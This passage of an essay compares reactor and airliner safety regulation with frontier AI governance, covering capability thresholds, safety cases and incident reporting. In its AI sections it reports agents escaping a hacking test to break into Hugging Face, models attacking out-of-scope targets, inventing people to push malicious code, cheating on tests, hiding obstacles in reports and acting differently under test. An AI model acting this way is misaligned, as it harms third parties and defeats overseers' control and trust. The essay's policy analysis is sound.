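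At the rate in WASH-1400, 20,000 reactor-years should have produced about one core melt. The chance of three or more separate accidents would have been about 8 per cent, and the chance of five or more independent melts 0.4 per cent. But the Fukushima melts were not independent, because one tsunami flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment that the plant's cooling depended on.

This comparison is not quite fair to Rasmussen, whose team studied American reactors. Chernobyl had a graphite core and no containment of the American kind. The large water-cooled plants in the United States have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. If WASH-1400's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 22 per cent, so the American record is consistent with the study. It is also consistent with a rate ten times as high, which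 would have given a 29 per cent chance of one melt or none. Half a century after the study, the record still does not distinguish well between the two rates.

The choice of which reactors to count matters a great deal in such a small record. Downer points out that nuclear experts responded to Chernobyl and Fukushima by stressing how different those plants were from their own. He argues that if those differences make the accidents irrelevant, the accident-free years of dissimilar reactors are irrelevant too.

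### What the early jets revealed

Airliners make so many flights that their accident record became informative much sooner than that of reactors. By one commonly quoted count, jets in the United States had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than two per million ten years later. The 1959 rate is based on so few flights that one more or one fewer crash would have changed it considerably, but the improvement was real. Downer cites a calculation that, by the 1990s, someone who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, which is about one chance in 10 million per flight.

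Three early problems show how differently the record could expose what certification had missed.

The two Lockheed Electras that broke up in 1959 and 1960 had a structural fault. Investigators found that if damage loosened an engine's mounting, the engine and propeller could wobble like a spinning top. As the wobble grew, its frequency fell until it matched the wing's natural frequency, and the wing shook until it broke off. Engineers had described this kind of wobble in theory in the 1930s. Lockheed had checked that the wing would not shake dangerously with the mountings intact, but had not checked it with a weakened mounting. The government limited the Electra's speed while Lockheed reproduced the effect in tests, and the company then strengthened the aircraft.

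The difficulty with the Boeing 727, a new three-engine jet, was how crews flew it. According to Time, four 727s crashed on final approach within about five months, beginning in August 1965. For a while it seemed the government might ground the type. The Civil Aeronautics Board blamed the pilots for one of the crashes, at Cincinnati, and found that the 727 had "no design deficiencies or unsatisfactory operating characteristics". But the aircraft could descend very steeply with its flaps out, and its engines needed several seconds to regain full thrust, so a pilot who noticed the descent too late could not stop it. Since 1958 the rules had accounted for slow engines in the climb after an abandoned landing, but they did not ensure that pilots would abandon a landing in time. Airlines changed their training, and the 727 then had a good record for its generation.

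The DC-10, a wide-bodied jet made by McDonnell Douglas, had a cargo door that could appear locked when it was not. In June 1972 the door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The sudden drop in pressure made part of the cabin floor collapse, damaging the control cables that ran through it, but the crew managed to land. A similar failure had occurred in a ground test two years earlier. The FAA considered ordering a repair at once, but accepted the manufacturer's offer to arrange it voluntarily. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had not received all the changes lost its door near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

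The Electra investigation is a good example of an industry learning quickly from a surprise. But the DC-10 case shows that information alone is not enough, because a test and a near-disaster had both revealed the fault, and the regulator could have made every airline fix it.

### One in a billion

Aviation regulators also began to set numerical targets. In the early 1960s the British wanted airliners to land automatically in fog. About one ordinary landing in a million then ended in a fatal accident, and the Air Registration Board decided that the automatic equipment should cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. Proving this by experience would have taken 30 million landings without a fatal accident, according to the 3/N rule.

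The better-known target is one in a billion flying hours. Regulators started from a record of roughly one fatal accident per million hours, of which faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth. That left one in 10 million hours for all the systems together. Assuming that an airliner had about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, each could occur no more than once in a billion hours:

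1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

Both targets were attempts to improve on a measured accident rate, unlike the nuclear figure of one in a million, which did not start from an accident record.

Manufacturers still had to show that a new system met the target, mainly by multiplying failure probabilities. If three independent systems each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes failures of systems that were not really independent. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that pilots learned to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after gliding out of the ash. In 1989 an engine exploded on a DC-10 and cut all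 three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and the industry had judged the loss of all three impossible.

### Downer's argument

Tests and calculations cannot establish that a system will fail only once in a billion hours, yet modern airliners seem to be about that reliable. Downer's *Rational Accidents* sets out to explain how this is possible, and why the same explanation does not work for reactors.

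Downer argues that tests and models always differ from the real world in some respects, and nobody can be sure which differences matter. This is no great problem for ordinary levels of reliability. But *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains that each tenfold improvement in reliability requires engineers to understand events ten times as rare, and that sooner or later one of their reasonable beliefs will be wrong. Downer calls the result a rational accident, because the engineers had good grounds for the belief that failed.

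His main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost 18 feet of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988. Its designers had divided the metal skin into small panels, with straps between them to stop a crack from spreading. A tear was supposed to open a single flap and let the air out safely, and the design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. But salt water had corroded the joints, fatigue cracks had formed in many places, and the roof tore past the straps. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the damaged aircraft.

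Downer argues that regulators judge a new airliner's reliability by looking at how its predecessors have performed and checking that the changes are small, rather than really predicting it from tests. This requires a great deal of service experience, a willingness to investigate every failure, and restraint about new designs, since lessons from the old aircraft would not otherwise apply to the new one. He notes that manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after air forces had used them for decades.

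His test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude, and only 14 entered service. Concorde made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. That is a rate of 20 per million flights, many times that of ordinary jets at the time. A single crash is weak evidence of the underlying rate, but before it happened, Concorde's crash-free record could have ruled out only rates worse than about 60 per million.

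Only about 400 reactors were in operation in 2011, and even similar ones differed from site to site. Downer concludes that nuclear regulators have to rely on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. He expects reactors to be less reliable than the calculations suggest, and wants governments to think more about evacuation and the consequences of a meltdown.

### How well the argument holds up

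Downer's account of aviation depends on how one defines a small change. He acknowledges that two other researchers, Slayton and Spinardi, found many aviation engineers who considered the move to composite airliners a radical innovation. The first jets also fit his account poorly. They differed sharply from piston airliners, and although the early flights were riskier, the accident rate fell within a decade, so experience can evidently accumulate quickly after a large change.

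An accident record can also mislead after small changes to a design. Boeing's 737 MAX was based on one of the most familiar airliners in the world, but two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019 after new software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Downer calls these disasters avoidable and blames a decline in Boeing's engineering culture. He may be right, but if so, a long service history and a stable design protect passengers only while the manufacturer examines each change honestly, and a regulator can't tell from the accident record whether it does.

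Nuclear engineers can reply that they do not need meltdowns to learn. The 169 dangerous events the NRC found in its incident reports are the same kind of material that airlines use. The Davis-Besse incident would have been enough to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island if the Three Mile Island operators had known about it. Some countries have also built reactors in series. France has dozens of very similar pressurised-water reactors, so a fault in one is a useful warning about the rest.

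These replies weaken Downer's claim that reactor builders can learn little from experience, but they do not solve the problem of measuring how often core melts occur. Even if a uniform fleet ran for 2,000 reactor-years without a core melt, that record would rule out only rates higher than about one per 670 reactor-years.

Lewis and colleagues recommended using fault trees and event trees to decide which safety problems deserved attention, and advised against relying on absolute values where the data were poor. WASH-1400 was much more useful for ranking problems than for estimating the total risk. Its figure of one in 20,000 still cannot be confirmed, but a regulator who had acted on its ranking in 1975 would have spent less time on large pipe breaks and more on stuck valves and operator error.

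## Evidence about frontier AI before and after release

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, usually start with an ability that could make a disaster possible, whereas a fault tree starts with a failure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Every policy in METR's original 2024 survey used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for further precautions. One example is being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

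The policies began as voluntary documents, but some governments now have rules on the same matters. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

### Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own policy the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

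On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, a model it was developing. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. Directed by experts, it also successfully attacked a hardened browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold.

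The 1948 distance rule for reactors was similar because it required more protection as the hazard grew. The AEC's cooling limits are a poorer match. They combined a number, 2,200°F, with a prescribed way of calculating it, while OpenAI's threshold depends on what its staff count as "many" and "hardened". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, found large gains but no success on any challenge in the hardest class. The model could still meet OpenAI's threshold, which does not require it to defeat every target. Another company could have decided from the same results that its model fell short, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to do so but did not.

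### Tests with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, often tests models without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, much as the BORAX-I team left the control rods out. The table compares two OpenAI models on one OpenAI test and two AISI tests.

| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's decoy test | Attempts to break into surrounding security systems instead of doing the task | 56 per cent of tests | None |
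| AISI's supply-chain simulation | Completed attacks on software outside the permitted scope | 6.3 per cent of runs | 29.2 per cent of runs |
| AISI's Zero Energy network | Control of the network's research section | No runs | All 11 completed runs |

The first two tests support opposite conclusions. For the decoy test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from an evaluation in which its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) OpenAI planted tempting targets near the task, and Astra left them alone. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as intended.

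Four weeks later AISI published its simulation, in which Astra ran supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive simulated developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside them.

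Skill may explain part of the difference between the models, because a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail to complete it. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models. The 29.2 per cent rate does not apply to ordinary use, where OpenAI's safeguards should block such attacks. AISI's main worry about its result was that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them, a problem that the BORAX-I reactor tests did not have.

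The decoy result needs even more caution. On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, to clarify how the decoy test related to Astra's training and to the July breach. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". If the training covered situations much like those in a test, a clean result shows less than it seems to. The Comet nose section had a similar problem, because an earlier test had strengthened it.

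Zero Energy tested what the models could do rather than whether they would hold back. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI simulated the network of a company doing sensitive research and did not plant a route into it. The agents could reach the network but had no login details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

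All 12 runs succeeded, but by the same reasoning as for accident-free reactor-years, that rules out only failure rates above about 22 per cent, and only for this network. The network was small, had no security staff watching it and lacked some recent software updates. A set-up mistake let the agents start further inside it than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

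Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. The simulated network poorly represents most companies' networks, but the result, like those of the semiscale cooling tests, showed the experimenters that their forecasts were unreliable.

Scores can also mislead when models cheat, because a tester who counts only solved tasks could mistake some of the cheating for skill. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI figures in which five models used shortcuts or forbidden actions in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs.

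### Limited release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but held back its most advanced cyber functions. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more security professionals. The ordinary version had stricter filters, which OpenAI expected to interrupt some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the interrupted work could include tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

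The testers were a little like an airline flying jets under a provisional certificate. Those jets carried no paying passengers, whereas the public could use Astra immediately, with filters restricting access to its dangerous functions. The safety of the release therefore depended on those filters and on the model's training. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers of protection to catch requests that the model does not refuse.

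Before release, OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since release, OpenAI has monitored Astra whenever it uses software tools, and the monitor can stop a task. Such monitoring provides the kind of evidence that the Civil Aeronautics Board gave up when it decided not to require flight recorders on provisionally certified jets.

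Results for one version may not hold for the next. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says that the new model omitted obstacles when reporting on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and showed more signs of recognising tests. At first it was also easier to persuade to break its rules. OpenAI tightened the default cyber limits, which made the model less useful for permitted security work. AI developers have much less basis than aircraft makers for judging which changes are small, so they can't rely on an earlier version's record in the same way.

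### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success.

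The proposal covers a risk that tests before release do not. An agent with internet access can do harm while it is still being trained or tested, just as a reactor can have an accident before its operator sells any electricity.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to do the following:

- Avoid rewarding a model for completing tasks by cheating.
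- Attack their own sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which agents work, to find weaknesses.
- Keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Watch agents as they work and alert someone on call if one misbehaves.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each case and that any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Managers in charge of training would also be held accountable for safety in their performance reviews.

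The closest historical match is the hazard summary report, except that a reactor's designer had to convince the outsiders on the ACRS, while OpenAI's reviewers would be its own research leaders, safety head and chief scientist. In that respect OpenAI's review is closer to Rickover's arrangement, where the office that built the reactors also approved them.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By 18 November, however, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already in use, along with safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before release. The AEC also approved reactors in stages, but here the company grants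 each approval itself.

### An incident record begins

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. In August OpenAI published a technical report and asked the public to distinguish that test from its products. Tests it ran after the breach suggested that the safeguards then protecting its released models would have prevented it.

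METR's independent investigation, published the same month, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Those that joined seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. A safety argument that treated each agent as an independent risk would not have accounted for so many agents acting together, much as the single-failure rule did not account for the Browns Ferry fire.

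On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its AI, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A set-up mistake had left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet.

AISI also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

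Nine of the 10 runs used Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran 35 times. Those rates, 21 and 3 per cent, are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means. One also left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the systems in scope but did not specify how agents could use the open internet.

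AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Reactor regulators had similarly extended their trust in containment from small plants to large ones. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found in a later review that it was very difficult to get Mythos 5 to stop the attack once it had begun, even by telling it that it was dealing with real developers.

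Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, reports six further incidents that OpenAI made public in September. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model meant to practise on a copy of a US government form had found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the government processed.

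By 30 October the security company Manifold had collected 59 public incidents in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median delay of 70 days before disclosure. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 per cent identified the exact model and version. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

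Nuclear engineers could divide accidents by reactor-years, but nobody has published a comparable total of use for AI agents, so these incidents cannot yet give an accident rate. Like the reports that the NRC searched for near misses, they are useful mainly for finding out what can go wrong. AISI concluded from its Astra simulation that information from earlier incidents is valuable for testing new models. It added that finding failures with no precedent remained "an urgent and open technical question".

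### Pauses and new precautions

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, citing both the breach and early evidence about Astra's abilities (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It held back a large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, by which time it had tightened security. In September it again paused training of its most capable models. It had resumed by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access.

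Those weeks gave OpenAI time to install new controls but not to learn how well they would work over years of use. The AEC's limit on reactor size lasted far longer, but the AEC imposed it only after utilities had begun building dozens of large plants. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped within weeks of its first serious incident.

The incidents changed practices at OpenAI and AISI. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and tests its training system by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors all internal use of models that have software tools. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

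### Who has to report

Existing laws did little to reveal these incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that California officials judged that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

In October the White House's new task force on advanced AI said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the practices define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human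 oversight and that no operator or attacker directed. A shared definition is a modest step, but it is needed to add up reports from different companies.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed on 28 October that countries start a small pilot for exchanging AI incident reports. He pointed to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He also said that information about the safety of frontier models currently comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models see serious failures too (*Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, The Straits Times).

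OpenAI has since called for common thresholds as well. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December, says that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or what would count as passing the check.

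## Whether this history answers the objection about AI

The objection that safety plans cannot work for AI as they did in older industries combines three claims:

- A safety plan works only if past accidents have shown which hazards it has to control.
- Frontier AI has no such accidents behind it.
- A plan required by law would therefore be empty, because nobody could know what to put in it.

Yann LeCun came close to this position in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. TechSpot quotes him comparing questions about the safety of human-level AI with asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when "Turbo-jets were not invented yet". Gizmodo describes an interview in which he likened regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. He is right that nobody can test a machine that does not exist. But American regulators wrote their rules for jet airliners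 in 1957, after the aircraft had been built but before they had an airline record, and frontier AI in 2026 is at a similar point.

More recent writers tend to accept the claim about accidents but reject the conclusion that planning is pointless. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, write that safety practices in traditional high-risk industries "evolved through incremental learning from accidents". They doubt that AI can follow the same path, because some of its possible harms are global or irreversible and its abilities may improve faster than its safeguards. They conclude that AI developers need to look harder for hazards in advance.

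Under a milder version of the objection, governments should wait for better evidence before regulating AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe calls to hold AI regulation to a high standard of proof and argue against setting that standard too high.

### Can anyone regulate without an accident record?

Regulators did write specific rules for reactors and jet airliners before either had an accident record. The AEC set dose limits for reactor sites in 1962 and temperature limits for emergency cooling in 1971, before any American power station had suffered the accident those limits were for. The Civil Aeronautics Board fixed climb gradients and runway margins before an American jet had carried a paying passenger. These rules were binding and burdened companies. The AEC, for example, expected its cooling limits to reduce the power of some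 reactors.

If this is right, it refutes the claim that safety plans depend on past accidents. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, explains that safety engineers distinguish a loss from a hazard, which is a condition of the system that could lead to a loss but hasn't yet. Engineers can find a hazard by studying the system, as the ACRS did in 1966 when its members asked what a molten core would do to a containment building.

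One could reply that reactors had precursors at Hanford and in submarines, and that jets had precursors in piston airliners and military aircraft. So perhaps these industries had the accident record they needed and are not counterexamples.

This is partly true of jets. The Board's rule against lifting the nose too high on take-off dealt with a danger that had already wrecked two Comets, and the new fatigue rules followed the crashes off Elba and Naples. Safety cases also emerged in some industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* dates their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. That was eight years after a fire at Windscale, but the reactor that burned was an air-cooled one for making plutonium, not a power station.

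The rejoinder is much weaker against the reactor rules. Hanford's reactors had no high-pressure pipes of the kind the AEC assumed would break, and no power station had had a core meltdown that tested its containment. The precursors were also falsely reassuring at times, as small reactors were about containment. AI developers also have precursors, in earlier models and in decades of experience with computer security. Close precursors make regulation easier, but the reactor rules show that regulators can write real requirements for an accident that has not happened with either the technology or its precursors.

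Frontier AI also has more of an accident record than it once did. AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026, and developers have published some of what went wrong. Frontier AI has a great deal of ordinary use as well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If each of them had one conversation in a week and none produced a certain kind of failure, the 3/N rule would rule out failure rates worse than about one in 230 million conversations.

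No regulator could have learned this much about reactors in a week. But the arithmetic works only if someone would notice every failure and the conversations are independent. It also provides little evidence about a rare user who is trying to make a weapon, and the early jets' record had the same gap.

### Are today's plans empty?

The claim that mandated plans would be empty has better support. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many taken from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The table also shows the score a company could reach by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

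| Part of the framework | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Analysis: how likely and how bad | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |

The scores date from December 2025 and measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it promises. Still, the companies do badly at both risk analysis and governance, which suggests that the missing accident record is not the main problem. If it were, they should do well at governance, because a company doesn't need an accident to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

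The right-hand column gives the objection more support. Even the best practices combined score only 39 per cent on analysis, which suggests that some of this work is hard without more experience. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, which is what a plan for a new technology needs most.

California's law may encourage vague frameworks. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes its own rules and pays for breaking them has a reason to promise little. Özcan found in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that in nuclear power, aviation, food and drugs, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and inspectors check that companies comply. AI still relied mainly on companies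 governing themselves.

So a mandated plan can be empty, largely because of who writes it and who checks it. A regulator could fix much of this now, but would find the analysis harder to fix and might fill a plan with precise requirements that turn out to be wrong.

### Did the early rules work?

The opposite complaint is that early regulation was lax or lucky. The AEC let companies start building Fermi and the large reactors of the 1960s while serious safety questions were still open, and its cooling rules focused on large pipe breaks rather than the kind of small leak that occurred at Three Mile Island.

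Japanese regulators before Fukushima had far more experience to draw on and still did badly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research which found that Japan's system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted despite formal compliance.

None of this supports the claim that safety plans need past accidents, since Japan's regulators had plenty of foreign accidents to learn from. But it does weaken any argument that assumes regulation worked just because it existed. It also suggests a better version of the objection, that plans written without an accident record contain many requirements but still miss the danger.

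The best answer is that safety margins chosen for one accident sometimes help in another. At Three Mile Island the containment held, and far less iodine escaped than the 1962 method would have predicted. That is real evidence in favour of the AEC's approach, but it comes from one accident, and there was no American nuclear industry without the AEC's rules to compare it with. Hatz reports that other scholars who draw lessons from nuclear history give the same warning, that it offers a single case and no counterfactual. Reactors and jets are also technologies that stayed in use after their early accidents. Passenger airships, which were abandoned soon after the Hindenburg fire of 1937, would be a less encouraging comparison.

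Many people think that effective regulation usually comes only after a disaster, and American steamboats fit that pattern. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Congress passed a law that year requiring inspections and "suitable" lifeboats, but did not define what was suitable or safe, and local judges chose the inspectors. In 1852, 33 days after at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, Congress required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Enforcement remained weak. The *Sultana* exploded in 1865 with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of whom died, but Congress did not create a national inspection service with broad powers until 1871.

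The steamboat history supports a political form of the objection, that governments will not enforce serious rules until people have died. It does not support the claim that regulators learn what to do from accidents, because Congress had a long list of explosions by 1838 and still needed three laws and 33 years to work out what to require.

Aviation also kept changing its methods long after it had an extensive accident record. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a shift between the late 1990s and the 2010s from fixed design requirements towards safety management systems, in which organisations continually look for hazards and estimate their likelihood and severity. The industry had recognised that an aircraft could meet every design standard and still crash because of how people, procedures and equipment interacted. Aviation therefore found fixed requirements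 like those of the 1950s insufficient, which is a reason for caution about copying them.

Although the AEC had no record of reactor accidents, everyone involved in its early decisions knew what had happened at Hiroshima. Several of the writers Hatz reviews point out that there is no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI. The AEC's caution may have depended on a fear of radiation, and AI regulators cannot count on a similar fear of AI, so it is harder to assume that they would be as strict.

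### Would these methods work on AI?

Even if the old rules worked, the same methods might not suit AI. Hatz argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

Reactor physics greatly helped regulators because engineers could calculate the iodine and decay heat in a core before any accident, and these quantities limited the possible harm. A frontier model has no comparable contents from which to calculate a limit. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave. They add that, unlike in mature safety-critical industries, nobody can yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

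Estimating potential harm from test results is also harder for AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts a chemical spill, where the danger is closely tied to the injury, with AI, where the risk may attach to a capability or a field of knowledge. A test might show that a model can explain a dangerous laboratory technique. To estimate the harm, someone still has to guess who would ask, whether they could carry it out, and what else would stop them.

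The broader version of the claim about accidents is that a safety plan needs either past accidents or a good theory of how the system fails, and AI arguably has neither. I think this version is much harder to dismiss than the original.

 

However, the theory of reactors was less complete than it looks in hindsight. The AEC's siting calculation included guesses, and good physics did not predict the SPERT explosion or the semiscale results. Regulators coped by assuming the worst about whatever they could not calculate. An AI regulator can do some of this by limiting an agent's access to things like networks, passwords and money, and inspectors can check those limits. These limits roughly cap what the agent can do by itself, but they do little about a person who learns something dangerous from a model and acts on it elsewhere.

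Destructive testing can reveal more about an AI model than it did about power reactors, but it is harder to do safely. BORAX-I was a small reactor quite unlike a power station, whereas an AI developer can test an exact copy of the model it plans to sell, thousands of times, without destroying it. However, the Idaho engineers were half a mile from the explosion, across open desert. An AI developer has to isolate the model by other means and may get it wrong, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test. Some disasters are also impossible to stage. Bengio and colleagues note that testing for certain abilities could mean prompting a model to do dangerous work, including parts of weapons development.

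The speed of AI development is another problem. Oyster Creek took six years from order to commercial service, and regulators still fell behind as plants grew larger. Bengio and colleagues say that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. This makes fixed numerical limits the hardest part of reactor regulation to apply to AI. The 2,200°F limit has lasted because reactors still use zirconium cladding. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that took both more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, so falling computing costs would gradually have taken powerful models out of the law.

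The Civil Aeronautics Board's approach is better suited to fast-changing technology. The Board revised its jet rules within a year, and officials could add conditions for a particular aircraft. A legislature can grant an agency that kind of authority once and let the agency work out the details. The agency would still need people who could understand each new AI model quickly enough to act.

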